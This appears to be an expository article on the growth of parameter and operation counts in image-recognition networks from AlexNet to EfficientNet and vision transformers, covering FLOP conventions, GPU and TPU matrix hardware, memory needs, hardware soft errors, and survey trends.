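# Growth in the size and operation counts of neural networks, and what it means for hardware demand and hardware faults

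## Parameters, operations, accelerators and hardware faults

An image-recognition network is a computer program that takes in the pixels of a picture and produces a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Its behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than from hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many example pictures until the scores are mostly right. After training, the weights stay fixed, and running the network on a new picture, which is called inference, is a long series of ordinary arithmetic operations.

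Since the neural network AlexNet won the yearly ImageNet contest for labelling photographs in 2012, the leading networks have grown to use far more weights and do far more arithmetic per picture. This growth matters to anyone who buys the chips that run them or relies on those chips to compute without errors.

### One picture through a convolutional network

A toy network for colour pictures 32 pixels on a side receives each picture as 3,072 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. Its first layer has 16 filters, each a block of 27 weights covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. The program places a filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the 27 products and records the sum. Then it slides the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. This sliding is the "convolution" in convolutional neural network, or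 CNN.

With a border of zeros around the picture, each filter has 1,024 positions, so the layer produces 16 grids of 1,024 numbers. A rule then replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting intermediate values, called activations, depend on the picture, unlike the weights. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "artificial neuron" for this pattern of a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear rule. A layer is a collection of artificial neurons whose outputs feed the next layer.

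In the toy network, the second layer has 32 filters, each with 144 weights because it covers 16 grids instead of three colours. These filters move two pixels at a time, which halves the grid's width and height to 16 by 16. Real networks follow much the same plan. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the widely used ResNet family, uses mostly 3-by-3 filters and doubles their number whenever the grid's width and height halve. At the end, the network averages each grid down to one number and passes the averages to a fully connected layer, in which every output has its own weight for every input. This last layer gives 1,000 scores in ResNet and ten in the toy network, and the highest score determines the answer.

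The toy network has 5,360 weights, not counting a few small added constants, but it performs about 1.6 million multiplications because it uses each filter weight at hundreds of positions. Either the number of parameters or the number of operations can therefore grow without the other. A third quantity, the memory footprint, is the total memory that the model's weights, activations and working space occupy while it runs.

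### The same job in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which does not use the sliding filters. It cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. Each of these patches is a list of 768 numbers. A learned matrix turns that list into a vector of fixed width, which also happens to be 768 in ViT-Base, the smallest model in the paper. The network adds a learned "position embedding" to each vector, because nothing else records where in the picture the patch came from. It also puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence.

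These 197 vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with two parts. The first part is attention, which lets every patch use information from every other patch. The network uses learned matrices to compute three new vectors from each vector: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one patch with the key of another, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for how much the first patch should take from the second. It converts each patch's scores into shares that add up to one, mixes the values of all the patches in those shares, and adds the mixture (after one more learned matrix) to the patch's own vector. ViT-Base runs 12 such comparisons in parallel in every layer. The second part of the layer processes each vector separately, with one fully connected step that widens it to 3,072 numbers and another that narrows it again. After the last layer, the final classifier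 uses only the class token.

Scoring one patch against another uses no weights of its own. Juvela (2024) points out in a university lecture, *Computational cost in Deep Learning*, that attention multiplies activations by activations. With 197 vectors, comparing every vector with every vector, itself included, yields 38,809 scores. Halving the side length of the patches quadruples their number and produces roughly sixteen times as many scores, while the number of weights hardly changes.

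Dosovitskiy and colleagues built ViT-Base with 86 million parameters, ViT-Large with 307 million and ViT-Huge with 632 million. At four bytes per parameter, ViT-Base takes up about 344 megabytes and ViT-Huge about 2.5 gigabytes, excluding activations.

### MACs, FLOPs and FLOP/s

Nearly all the arithmetic in both networks consists of multiply-accumulates (MACs), each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part, and the plural is FLOPs, with a lowercase s. A MAC contains one multiplication and one addition, so it should count as two FLOPs. FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations a chip can do per second.

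Much of the vision literature reports MACs as FLOPs. The ResNet paper does so openly, giving its 34-layer network "3.6 billion FLOPs (multiply-adds)". *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a thesis, explains that a MAC is strictly two operations but, "following the convention", uses the two terms interchangeably. *A Highly Effective Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks with Modified Beam-Search* (2021) reports no clear consensus in the literature and counts one operation per MAC. Chip makers count two, so *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) doubles the counts it takes from vision papers when comparing models with chips.

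This mistake is easy to make and hard to spot afterwards. *Transfer Learning for Action Unit Recognition* (2018) reprints the ResNet table, which lists 3.8 billion FLOPs for the 50-layer network and 7.6 billion for the 101-layer one. Desislavov and colleagues list 7.6 billion for the 50-layer network. The same FLOP count can therefore refer to two different models, one of which needs twice as many operations as the other.

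Mixing the conventions also distorts estimates of how many chips a job needs. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the company's A100 chip a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiply-add as two operations. Dividing that peak by 7.6 billion operations per picture gives a ceiling of about 41,000 pictures a second for ResNet-50. Using the older table's 3.8 billion instead doubles the ceiling, only because that figure counts each multiply-add as one. Real throughput is lower than either ceiling. The capital S in FLOPS doesn't reliably indicate a rate, since many authors also use it for a count. From here on, one MAC always equals two FLOPs, and rates always include "per second".

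### How a GPU and a TPU do the multiplication

An accelerator is a chip built to do many MACs at once. The two most important here are the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing computer graphics, and Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), designed for neural networks from the start. Both run neural network layers as matrix multiplications. A fully connected layer already multiplies a matrix of weights by a matrix of activations. Software turns a convolution into a matrix multiplication by writing each filter as a row of one matrix and the input values the filter covers at each position as a column of another. The first layer of the toy network then becomes a 16-by-27 matrix times a 27-by-1,024 matrix.

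A GPU divides its work among many cores, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. The A100 has 108 and the later H100 has 132, according to *How to Think About GPUs*. The weights and activations start out in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor; an A100 has up to 80 gigabytes of it. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, the software divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles, say 256 by 128 numbers, and assigns each tile to a core. The core fetches a strip of weights and the matching strip of activations, multiplies them and adds the result to its tile. It repeats this with the next strips until it has covered the whole inner dimension of the product. The numbers pass from HBM through a cache that all the cores share, and each core keeps what it is using in small, fast memories of its own.

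Inside each core, special matrix units called Tensor Cores do most of the multiplying, on small blocks at a time. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiply Accelerators*, the H100 reaches over 1,000 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic with these units and roughly 200 trillion without them.

A TPU does the same sum on a fixed grid of multiply-add cells. The first one, which Google put into its data centres in 2015, had a grid of 256 by 256, or 65,536 cells, working on 8-bit whole numbers. At 700 million cycles a second and two operations per cell per cycle, its peak was about 92 trillion operations a second, the figure Jouppi and colleagues report. The grid is a systolic array, in which data moves from each cell to its neighbour in a regular beat. The chip first loads a block of weights, one into each cell, and then activations enter from the left. Each cell multiplies the activation by its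 weight, adds the partial sum from the cell above and passes the new sum down. Finished sums come out at the bottom.

The first TPU stored weights in 8 gibibytes of separate memory chips and activations in a 24-mebibyte buffer on the processor, which had another 4 mebibytes for collecting the sums. On more recent TPUs, both start in HBM and move to the grid through a fast on-chip memory, as How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* explains, and results that do not fit on the chip go back to HBM.

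GPUs with Tensor Cores are more similar to TPUs than Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* suggests. The page says that a GPU has to access its registers or shared memory for every calculation, while a TPU needs no memory access during a matrix multiplication. This is a fair description of a GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, but it leaves out the Tensor Cores. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) treats those as systolic too, with the main difference being that a TPU keeps one matrix fixed in its cells while NVIDIA's units pass both matrices through.

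On either chip, fetching numbers can take longer than multiplying them. Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory, indicates which of the two limits speed. In one example from NVIDIA, a fully connected layer does 315 operations per byte when it processes 512 inputs together, because each weight is fetched once and used for all of them. With a single input, it does about one operation per byte, and the multipliers are mostly idle.

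### When the hardware goes wrong

All these numbers are stored and moved as bits in memory cells and wires, and now and then a bit takes the wrong value. A soft error is a temporary fault that leaves the hardware undamaged. The textbook cause is a neutron, produced when a cosmic ray hits the upper atmosphere, that strikes the silicon and releases enough charge to flip a stored bit. Writing a new value to the cell clears the error. A permanent fault is lasting damage or a manufacturing defect, such as a multiplier with one output line stuck at 0. Some permanent faults are hard to find because they cause errors only at certain temperatures or voltages, or when the hardware processes certain numbers.

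The effect of a fault depends heavily on which value it changes and which bit it flips. A flipped bit in an activation usually affects only the picture being processed, but one in a weight stays in memory and is used for every later picture until someone reloads the model. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 gives about 0.50000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

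Many faults have no effect, because the program overwrites the bad value before reading it or because the rule that zeroes negative numbers removes it. Others crash or hang the program or make the hardware raise an error, which delays the work but alerts the operator. A fault can also cause silent data corruption (SDC), a wrong result with no error signal. Even this may be harmless in a classifier if the scores shift slightly but the top label stays the same. An SDC that changes the final answer is called a critical SDC. Researchers often study these outcomes by fault injection, which means corrupting bits or values on purpose, usually in software, and observing the output. The bit error rate is the share of bits they flip, though studies differ on which bits they include in the total.

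Engineers measure hardware failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one expected failure per billion hours of operation. A chip rated at 1,000 FIT would fail on average once every million hours, or about 114 years. Ten thousand such chips running together would average one failure every 100 hours. A FIT figure means little without a definition of failure, because a chip's rate of flipped bits can be far higher than its rate of wrong answers.

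The standard protection against memory errors is an error-correcting code, or ECC. The memory stores a few extra bits with each word, computed from the word's contents, and checks them when the word is read. The common version, SECDED, corrects any single flipped bit in a word and detects any two, but three or more may go undetected. Google treated SECDED as a minimum for its data centres. When Jouppi and colleagues chose chips to compare with the first TPU, they considered only those with SECDED on both internal and external memory, which ruled out NVIDIA's Maxwell generation. ECC protects only stored bits, however. If a multiplier produces a wrong product, the memory stores it with a valid code, so the check does not detect the error.

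### Two claims about growth

In *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025) argue that growth in model size has led to an "explosion" in operations per task and to larger memory footprints, and so to a need for specialised chips. Demand for accelerators also depends on how many people use the models and how quickly the chips improve. For example, Jouppi and colleagues report that the push for Google's first TPU came in 2013 from a projection that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing its data centres needed. They also report that CNNs made up only 5% of the chip's workload in 2016.

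The second claim is that growth makes faults from stray neutrons and hidden defects more likely, because more weights and activations occupy more memory cells, and more operations keep more circuitry busy for longer.

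## Calculating a model's size and operation count from its design

Both claims start from counts of weights, activations and operations. Calculating these counts requires only a list of the network's layers and the size of the input image, so nobody has to train or run the network.

### Convolutional layers

Take a layer whose filters cover k by k positions. C grids of numbers, usually called channels, come in and M channels go out. Each filter needs k²C weights, one for every position in every incoming channel, and the layer has one filter per outgoing channel:

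weights = k²CM

If each outgoing channel is H numbers high and W numbers wide, the program places every filter at HW positions. At each position it uses each weight once, which costs one MAC:

MACs = k²CMHW

Both formulas leave out the small added constants, called biases, and the rule that zeroes negative numbers. The formulas give 432 weights and 442,368 MACs for the toy network's first layer, where k = 3, C = 3, M = 16 and the grid is 32 by 32.

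Dividing the MAC count by the weight count shows that each weight is used in HW MACs. This ratio varies widely between layers. The design table in *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) shows that ResNet-50 has layers with 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels on a 56-by-56 grid. Each of these layers has 36,864 weights and needs 115.6 million MACs, or 3,136 per weight.

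VGG-16, a 16-layer network from Simonyan and Zisserman's *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), has a layer with the same filter size and number of channels. *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), a master's thesis, lists this layer at 36,928 parameters, which is the same 36,864 weights plus 64 biases. In VGG-16 the layer works on a 224-by-224 grid, so the same number of weights requires 1.85 billion MACs, sixteen times as many.

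VGG-16's first fully connected layer takes in 512 channels of 7 by 7 numbers, 25,088 in all, and connects each number to 4,096 outputs. It therefore has 102.8 million weights and, because it uses each weight once per picture, does 102.8 million MACs. That is almost 2,800 times as many weights as the ResNet-50 layer has, but about 11% less arithmetic. The convolution formula still applies because the layer is equivalent to a convolution with 7-by-7 filters, which fit on a 7-by-7 grid in only one position. Simonyan and Zisserman treat it this way when testing the network. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) gives the layer 206 million FLOPs, which agrees with the MAC count if each MAC counts as two FLOPs.

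In VGG-16, the three fully connected layers contain 124 million of the 138 million parameters but perform less than 1% of the MACs. The 13 convolutional layers perform the rest. The MACs for all 16 layers add up to 15.5 billion, the same total that *Handwritten Bangla Character Recognition Using The State-of-Art Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives.

The same imbalance explains why making Simonyan and Zisserman's network deeper increased its operation count much more than its parameter count. Their smallest version has 11 layers and 133 million parameters, and their largest has 19 layers and 144 million parameters, an 8% increase in parameters. All the added layers are convolutions, so by the formula the MACs rise from 7.6 billion to 19.6 billion.

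Designers use these formulas to decide how to distribute operations across layers. VGG and ResNet double the channels when the grid's height and width halve. This makes k²CM four times larger and HW four times smaller, so the MACs per layer stay the same. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* gives this as the reason for the rule. Simonyan and Zisserman used a similar calculation to justify their small filters. Three 3-by-3 layers in a row cover the same area of the input as a single 7-by-7 layer. With C channels throughout, the three layers need 27C² weights, while the single layer needs 49C², or 81% more. On a grid of fixed size, the MACs differ by the same percentage.

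Some newer convolutions need one more term. In ResNeXt, the network introduced in *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks*, the 3-by-3 layers split their channels into 32 groups, and each filter covers only the channels in its own group. This divides both formulas by 32. A ResNeXt-50 layer with 128 channels then has 4,608 weights, an eighth as many as the 64-channel layer in ResNet-50. The designers spent the savings on wider layers around it, and the two networks end up with almost the same total, 4.2 and 4.1 billion MACs. (The original ResNet table gives ResNet-50 3.8 billion, probably because later versions shrink the grid slightly later within some blocks.)

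### The EfficientNet scaling rule

To get a bigger network, designers often stretch one that already works. They can add layers (depth), add channels to every layer (width) or feed in larger pictures (resolution). Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, give the cost of doing so for ordinary convolutions:

operations ∝ depth × width² × resolution²

This follows from the operation count per layer, k²CMHW. Doubling the number of similar layers doubles the total operations. Doubling the width doubles both C and M, and doubling the resolution doubles both H and W, so either change multiplies the operations by four.

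Desislavov and colleagues cite Tan and Le for this rule but print it as a sum, d + w² + r², when it should be a product. If d, w and r all start at 1, doubling the resolution raises the sum from 3 to 6, so the operations would only double. When Tan and Le doubled the resolution of ResNet-50, the count quadrupled, from 4.1 billion to 16.4 billion. Making the network four times as deep gave 16.2 billion. Doubling the width gave 14.7 billion, about a tenth less than the rule predicts. A small part of that gap arises because the first layer always receives three colours, however wide the rest of the network is. The misprint probably comes from Tan and Le's wording, which lists "d, w², r²" with commas. It doesn't affect the trends that Desislavov and colleagues report, because they took their operation counts from papers and measuring software.

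Tan and Le found that increasing depth, width and resolution together gives better accuracy than using the same number of operations to increase only one of them. After a small search on their starting network, EfficientNet-B0, they multiplied depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and resolution by 1.15 at each step. Each step therefore multiplies the number of operations by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.92, close to their target of 2. It multiplies the number of weights by only 1.2 × 1.1², or about 1.45, because resolution does not affect the number of weights.

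The difference compounds, so seven such steps would multiply the operations by 96 and the weights by 14. The largest model in the family, EfficientNet-B7, has 37 billion MACs and 66 million parameters, compared with 0.39 billion and 5.3 million for B0. Those are increases of 95 times and 12 times, so the rule works well even though EfficientNet's blocks include some convolutions in which each filter covers a single channel.

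### Transformer layers

The patch vectors and the class token of a vision transformer, together called tokens, all pass through the same weight matrices. Let N be the number of tokens and D the width of each vector.

The attention part has four D-by-D matrices, one each for the queries, keys, values and final mixture, which makes 4D² weights. The second part has two fully connected steps, one that widens each vector to 4D numbers and one that narrows it back to D, with 4D² weights each. A layer therefore has about 12D² weights. Every token passes through every matrix once, so these matrices require 12ND² MACs.

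The comparisons between tokens add more. Scoring one token against another takes D MACs, and there are N² pairs, so the scores cost N²D. Splitting the work into 12 parallel comparisons makes no difference, because each comparison uses only a twelfth of the vector. Mixing the values in the resulting shares costs another N²D. For the layer as a whole:

weights ≈ 12D²

MACs ≈ 12ND² + 2N²D

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the attention part of this formula as 4ND² + 2N²D, using different letters. Both formulas omit softmax, the step that turns the scores into shares.

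As pictures get larger, the matrix term grows in proportion to the number of tokens, N, and the attention term grows with the square of N. The two terms are equal when N is six times the width, D. For a width of 768, that means 4,608 tokens, or a picture about 1,090 pixels on a side cut into 16-pixel patches. At the usual 224 pixels on a side, the attention term is only about 4% of the matrix term.

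Liu and colleagues wanted much smaller patches, which make the N² term a serious problem. Their Swin Transformer begins with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so a 224-pixel picture becomes 3,136 tokens. In the 128-wide version, comparing all of them with each other would take about 2.5 billion MACs in a single layer. Each token in Swin instead attends only to the 49 tokens in its own 7-by-7 window, which replaces 2N²D with 2 × 49 × ND and reduces the count to about 39 million. The windows shift between layers, so information can still spread across the picture.

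### Counting ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, so it has L = 12 layers and D = 768. N is 197 at 224 pixels and 577 at 384 pixels, where there are 24 by 24 patches plus the class token. The table gives the full count, with MACs rounded to the nearest million.

| Part | Parameters | MACs at 224 pixels (millions) | MACs at 384 pixels (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning patches into vectors | 590,592 | 116 | 340 |
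| Class token and position embeddings | 152,064 | – | – |
| Matrices in the 12 layers (12D² each) | 84,934,656 | 16,732 | 49,007 |
| Attention scores and mixing | none | 715 | 6,137 |
| Biases and rescaling steps in and after the layers | 121,344 | not counted | not counted |
| Final classifier, 1,000 labels | 769,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 86,567,656 | 17,564 | 55,484 |

The parameter total exactly matches the one on PyTorch's documentation page *torchvision.models.vit b 16*. The page also lists 17.56 "GFLOPS", but this figure is actually in billions of MACs, so ViT-B/16 does 35.1 billion FLOPs per picture.

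Increasing the image's width and height from 224 to 384 pixels multiplies its area by 2.9 and the MACs by 3.2. The only new parameters are 380 extra position embeddings, which bring the total to 86.9 million. *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) lists the same 86.9 million parameters and 55.5 billion MACs, though it too labels the MACs as FLOPs.

Changing the patch size can move the parameter and MAC counts in opposite directions. With patches of 32 pixels instead of 16, a 224-pixel picture gives 50 tokens, and the MACs fall to about 4.4 billion. The parameters rise slightly, to about 88 million, because each patch holds four times as many numbers and the matrix that turns it into a vector must be larger.

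A hand count like this can also catch mistakes in published figures. *Lightweight Deep Learning for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2024), a survey, lists ViT-B/16 at 384 pixels with 17.6 billion operations, which is the count for 224 pixels. The speed listed beside it, 85.9 images a second, is the one Liu and colleagues give for 384 pixels. Multiplying the two numbers therefore gives less than a third of the operations the chip actually performed each second.

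A smaller disagreement appears in *Model card for vit_base_patch16_224.sam_in1k*, a description of the same design on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. It lists 16.9 billion MACs at 224 pixels. The table's total without the attention row is 16.85 billion, so the tool probably counted only layers with weights. The omission matters little at 224 pixels, but at 384 pixels it would leave out 11% of the MACs.

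### Memory for running the model

ViT-B/16's exact parameter count works out to 346 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, 173 megabytes at 16 bits and 87 at 8 bits. Changing the number format does not change the number of MACs. PyTorch lists the file at 330.3 MB because, like many programs, it counts a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes. VGG-16 needs much more space than ViT-B/16, 553 megabytes at 32 bits, although it does fewer MACs.

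Activations take memory in addition to the parameters. A convolutional layer produces MHW activations. In the early layers, where the grid is large, they can far outnumber the parameters. VGG-16's first layer has 1,792 parameters, about 7 kilobytes, but outputs 3.2 million numbers, or 12.8 megabytes, for one picture. In ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels, the largest single set of activations is the widened vectors, 197 by 3,072 numbers, which take 2.4 megabytes.

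During inference, the program can discard a layer's activations once nothing later needs them, so peak memory depends on the few largest sets that have to exist at the same time. These activations still add up because accelerators process many pictures together. Twelve sets of attention scores, one for each parallel comparison, contain 466,000 numbers per picture at 224 pixels and 4 million at 384. That is 8.6 times as many, while the number of weights, and therefore the file size, stays practically the same. Touvron and colleagues measured ViT-B's peak memory with 256 pictures at once at 2,078 megabytes for 224 pixels and 8,956 for 384.

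### Memory for training the model

Training needs all of the above, as well as space for gradients. After the network has processed a batch of pictures, the program works backwards from the errors in the scores to compute a gradient for every parameter. The gradient is a number that gives the direction in which to change the parameter and how strongly the error responds. Gradients take up as much space as the parameters.

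The optimizer, the procedure that applies the changes, usually needs memory of its own. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models with Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. If every value is stored in 32 bits, the parameter takes four bytes, the gradient four and the two averages eight, for a total of 16 bytes per parameter. That comes to 1.39 gigabytes for ViT-B/16. Simonyan and Zisserman trained VGG-16 with momentum, a simpler method that keeps one running average and needs 12 bytes per parameter.

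Saved activations usually take far more. To find the gradient of a weight, the program needs the activation that the weight multiplied, so it cannot discard activations as it does during inference. A straightforward program has to keep the following for each transformer layer:

- the incoming vectors and a rescaled copy of them (2ND numbers);
- the queries, keys and values (3ND);
- the mixed values, before the last attention matrix (ND);
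- the vectors entering the second part and their rescaled copy (2ND);
- the widened vectors, before and after the nonlinear rule between the two matrices (8ND);
- the attention shares, N² for each parallel comparison.

This comes to 16ND + 12N² for a layer of ViT-B/16, or 2.9 million numbers at 224 pixels. Its twelve layers give 34.6 million numbers per picture, which take 139 megabytes at 32 bits each. The Hugging Face card lists only 16.5 million activations for the model. Counting only the outputs of layers with weights gives that figure, which leaves out the attention shares and the rescaled copies.

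A batch of 256 pictures then needs 35.5 gigabytes for saved activations. The parameters, gradients and Adam's stored values add 1.4 gigabytes, for a total of 36.9 gigabytes, over a hundred times the size of the parameters. This would fit on an A100 with 80 gigabytes. However, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used batches of 4,096 pictures. By the same arithmetic, a ViT-B/16 batch of that size would need about 567 gigabytes for activations alone, so the work has to be split across chips or into smaller portions.

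The total is an estimate for a straightforward implementation. Storing activations in 16 bits roughly halves the memory they use. Some software discards activations and recomputes them when needed, which saves memory but adds operations. Touvron and colleagues saved memory by training ViT-Huge, which uses 14-pixel patches, on 126-pixel pictures instead of 224-pixel ones. This cut the number of patches per picture from 256 to 81. They then fine-tuned the model briefly at 224 pixels. They report that this approach more than halved both the training time and the number of GPUs they needed.

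Training also takes more arithmetic than inference. In the backward pass, each weight matrix takes part in two products, one that gives the gradients of its weights and one that passes the error to the previous layer. Each takes as many MACs as the original forward product, so a training step takes about three times the MACs of inference, or 52.7 billion per picture for ViT-B/16. Touvron and colleagues' default was 400 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. At 224 pixels, that comes to about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ MACs, or 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. An A100 would take two days at its 16-bit peak, and longer in practice because real training jobs run below the peak.

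### Running time and the choice of model

Two days is only a lower limit, and an operation count cannot give much more than that, because running time also depends on how well the work divides among the chip's cores and how many bytes the job has to move. In *Vision Transformer Computation and Resilience for Dynamic Inference* (2022), Sreedhar, Clemons and colleagues found that convolutions made up 89% of the FLOPs in a Swin model that labels every pixel of a picture, but only 42% of its running time on an NVIDIA GPU.

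The formulas also don't predict which networks people will build. In Tan and Le's comparison, SENet, the 2017 ImageNet winner, has 146 million parameters, uses 42 billion MACs and reaches 82.7% accuracy. Their own EfficientNet-B4 is about as accurate, at 82.9%, with 19 million parameters and 4.2 billion MACs. Whether vision models as a whole have grown therefore depends on which of these designs researchers published and engineers adopted, which only a survey of actual models can show.

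## Surveys of published vision models since 2012

The most detailed survey of operation counts in vision models covers 2012 to 2021. Desislavov and colleagues released it in 2021 and published a revised version in a journal in 2023. They wanted to know whether the energy needed for one prediction was growing as fast as the number of parameters, which required the operation counts of many well-known networks.

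The survey covers image classifiers chosen for their popularity and accuracy. Popularity was judged by citations on Google Scholar and appearances in other papers' comparisons. The measure of accuracy was top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test pictures for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct. Accuracy counted for more with recent models, which had had little time to collect citations. The numbers came from the original papers where possible, and otherwise from later papers, public databases or a counting tool run on the model's code.

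AlexNet's designers ran the network on ten crops of each image and averaged the predictions, which raises accuracy but takes ten times the operations. To make the entries comparable, Desislavov and colleagues recorded only single-crop accuracy and matched each operation count to the image size used at inference.

The resulting table has 94 entries, and its figures for three EfficientNet models are close to those from other sources. Hugging Face's *Model card for tf_efficientnet_b2.in1k* lists 1.0 billion MACs for EfficientNet-B2, which matches the survey's 2.0 billion FLOPs because one MAC counts as two FLOPs. For EfficientNet-B7, PromptLayer's *tf_efficientnet_b7.ns_jft_in1k* gives 38.3 billion MACs, compared with 37 billion in the survey. For EfficientNetV2-L, PyTorch lists 56.08 "GFLOPS", meaning billions of MACs, compared with 53 billion in the survey. These differences are small relative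 to the several hundredfold growth.

### From AlexNet to EfficientNet-L2

AlexNet needs 1.42 billion FLOPs per picture and reaches 56.5% accuracy. EfficientNet-L2, a greatly enlarged EfficientNet at the other end of the survey's main comparison, needs about 1,040 billion FLOPs and reached 90.2% with a training method called Meta Pseudo Labels. That is a 730-fold increase in FLOPs, or nine and a half doublings. Desislavov and colleagues date the 90.2% result to 2021, which gives one doubling about every 11 months.

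This rate depends on the choice of endpoints. The survey's table dates the 90.2% result to March 2020, but it also lists the same network, with the same operation count, in November 2019, when a different training method had brought it to 88.4%. Counting to November 2019 shortens the doubling time to about nine and a half months. The table also includes a model with a higher operation count, the vision transformer ViT-G/14 from June 2021, at 5,270 billion FLOPs. That is 3,700 times AlexNet's count and gives a doubling every nine months. The operation counts for both EfficientNet-L2 and ViT-G/14 are the survey's estimates, so "every 9 to 11 months" is about as precise as the data allow.

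Parameter counts grew far less than operation counts, from 61 million in AlexNet to 480 million in EfficientNet-L2, an eightfold increase. Image size explains much of the difference. AlexNet takes images 224 pixels on a side, while EfficientNet-L2 ran at 800 pixels, almost 13 times the area, which adds operations but no parameters. A version of EfficientNet-L2 in the survey that runs at 600 pixels has the same 480 million parameters but needs only 585 billion FLOPs.

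The growth factor for operations was about 93 times that for parameters, and higher image resolution accounts for a factor of only 13. Most of the rest comes from AlexNet's three fully connected layers. Like those in VGG-16, they hold most of the weights (58.6 million of 61 million) but perform few of the MACs (8%). Fully connected layers make up very little of EfficientNet-L2. AlexNet's convolutional layers have only 2.5 million weights, so the number of convolutional weights in the leading networks grew well over a hundredfold. The eightfold growth in total parameters is still the right figure for the memory needed to store the model.

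Models with more parameters usually need more operations. Across their whole survey, Desislavov and colleagues report a correlation between the two of 0.772 for CNNs and 0.994 for transformers. The correlation is lower for CNNs because the number of operations per weight varies with each layer's grid size, whereas a transformer uses nearly all its weights once per token.

Recomputing the correlation between parameters and operations from the table's 20 transformer entries gives 0.99 with the very large ViT-G/14 and 0.96 without it, which is still high. But a single model's parameter count does not reliably indicate its operation count, as the counts for ViT-B/16 at 224 and 384 pixels showed.

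### The same accuracy for fewer operations

While the leading networks grew, networks that use about as many operations as AlexNet became much more accurate. MobileNet reached 70.6% in 2017 with 1.14 billion FLOPs, and a widened MobileNetV2 reached 74.7% in 2018 with 1.18 billion. In 2019, EfficientNet-B1 reached 79.1% with 1.40 billion, almost exactly AlexNet's count. It has 7.8 million parameters, about an eighth as many as AlexNet.

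Some of the later accuracy gains come from training. The Noisy Student method raised EfficientNet-B1's accuracy to 81.5% by using 300 million extra images, and the network still performs 1.40 billion FLOPs per prediction. The extra computation happens once, during training, whereas inference happens every time someone uses the model.

Some later models roughly matched the accuracy of earlier ones with far fewer operations. VGG-19 reached 72.4% accuracy in 2014 with 39.3 billion FLOPs and 144 million parameters. By January 2018, the standard MobileNetV2 reached 72.0% with 0.6 billion FLOPs and 3.4 million parameters, about 66 times fewer operations and 42 times fewer parameters. The largest AmoebaNet-A reached 83.9% in early 2018 with 208 billion FLOPs, and EfficientNetV2-S matched it in April 2021 with 17.6 billion. Neither of these last two models used training images from outside ImageNet.

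Over the period the survey covers, the number of FLOPs needed fell less for models near record accuracy. EfficientNet-L2, which reached 88.4% accuracy in late 2019, needed 1,040 billion FLOPs. Fifteen months later, a CNN called NFNet-F4+ reached 89.2% with 734 billion, a reduction of less than a third.

Desislavov and colleagues conclude that a record-setting model usually needs a huge number of operations, but that within a couple of years someone publishes a similarly accurate model that needs far fewer. They add that these more efficient models are usually the ones that become popular in industry. This is plausible, since companies pay for every prediction, but the survey has no deployment figures to support it. If it holds, a company content with a fixed accuracy needs less computing per picture over time, while one that always wants the most accurate model needs more.

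### Record-setters and all models

The survey's trend line for operation counts rises exponentially when fitted to each year's most accurate model, but much more slowly when fitted to all the models.

They differ because a new record usually comes from the largest network of its generation. The same papers often include smaller versions, and other researchers design networks for phones. The table has 20 entries for 2019. Of these, 17 are EfficientNets trained in one of two ways, and they range from 0.78 to 1,040 billion FLOPs.

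Taking the median of the table's entries for each year makes the effect of selection visible:

| Year | Entries | Median FLOPs per picture (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 31 |
| 2015 | 5 | 11 |
| 2016 | 8 | 13 |
| 2017 | 10 | 18 |
| 2018 | 7 | 46 |
| 2019 | 20 | 8 |
| 2020 | 14 | 97 |
| 2021 | 24 | 43 |

The median operation count in 2021 is about 30 times AlexNet's but only 1.4 times the 2014 median, which is based on two VGG networks and GoogLeNet. The median drops in 2019 because the surveys list every size of EfficientNet, including the small ones. An average growth rate for all published models therefore depends heavily on which papers a survey includes and how many versions of each network it lists.

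The line through the record-setting models is the better guide to how much memory and computing the most accurate model needs, and to how many stored bits it exposes to faults. The line through all models gives a rough idea of what engineers can choose from.

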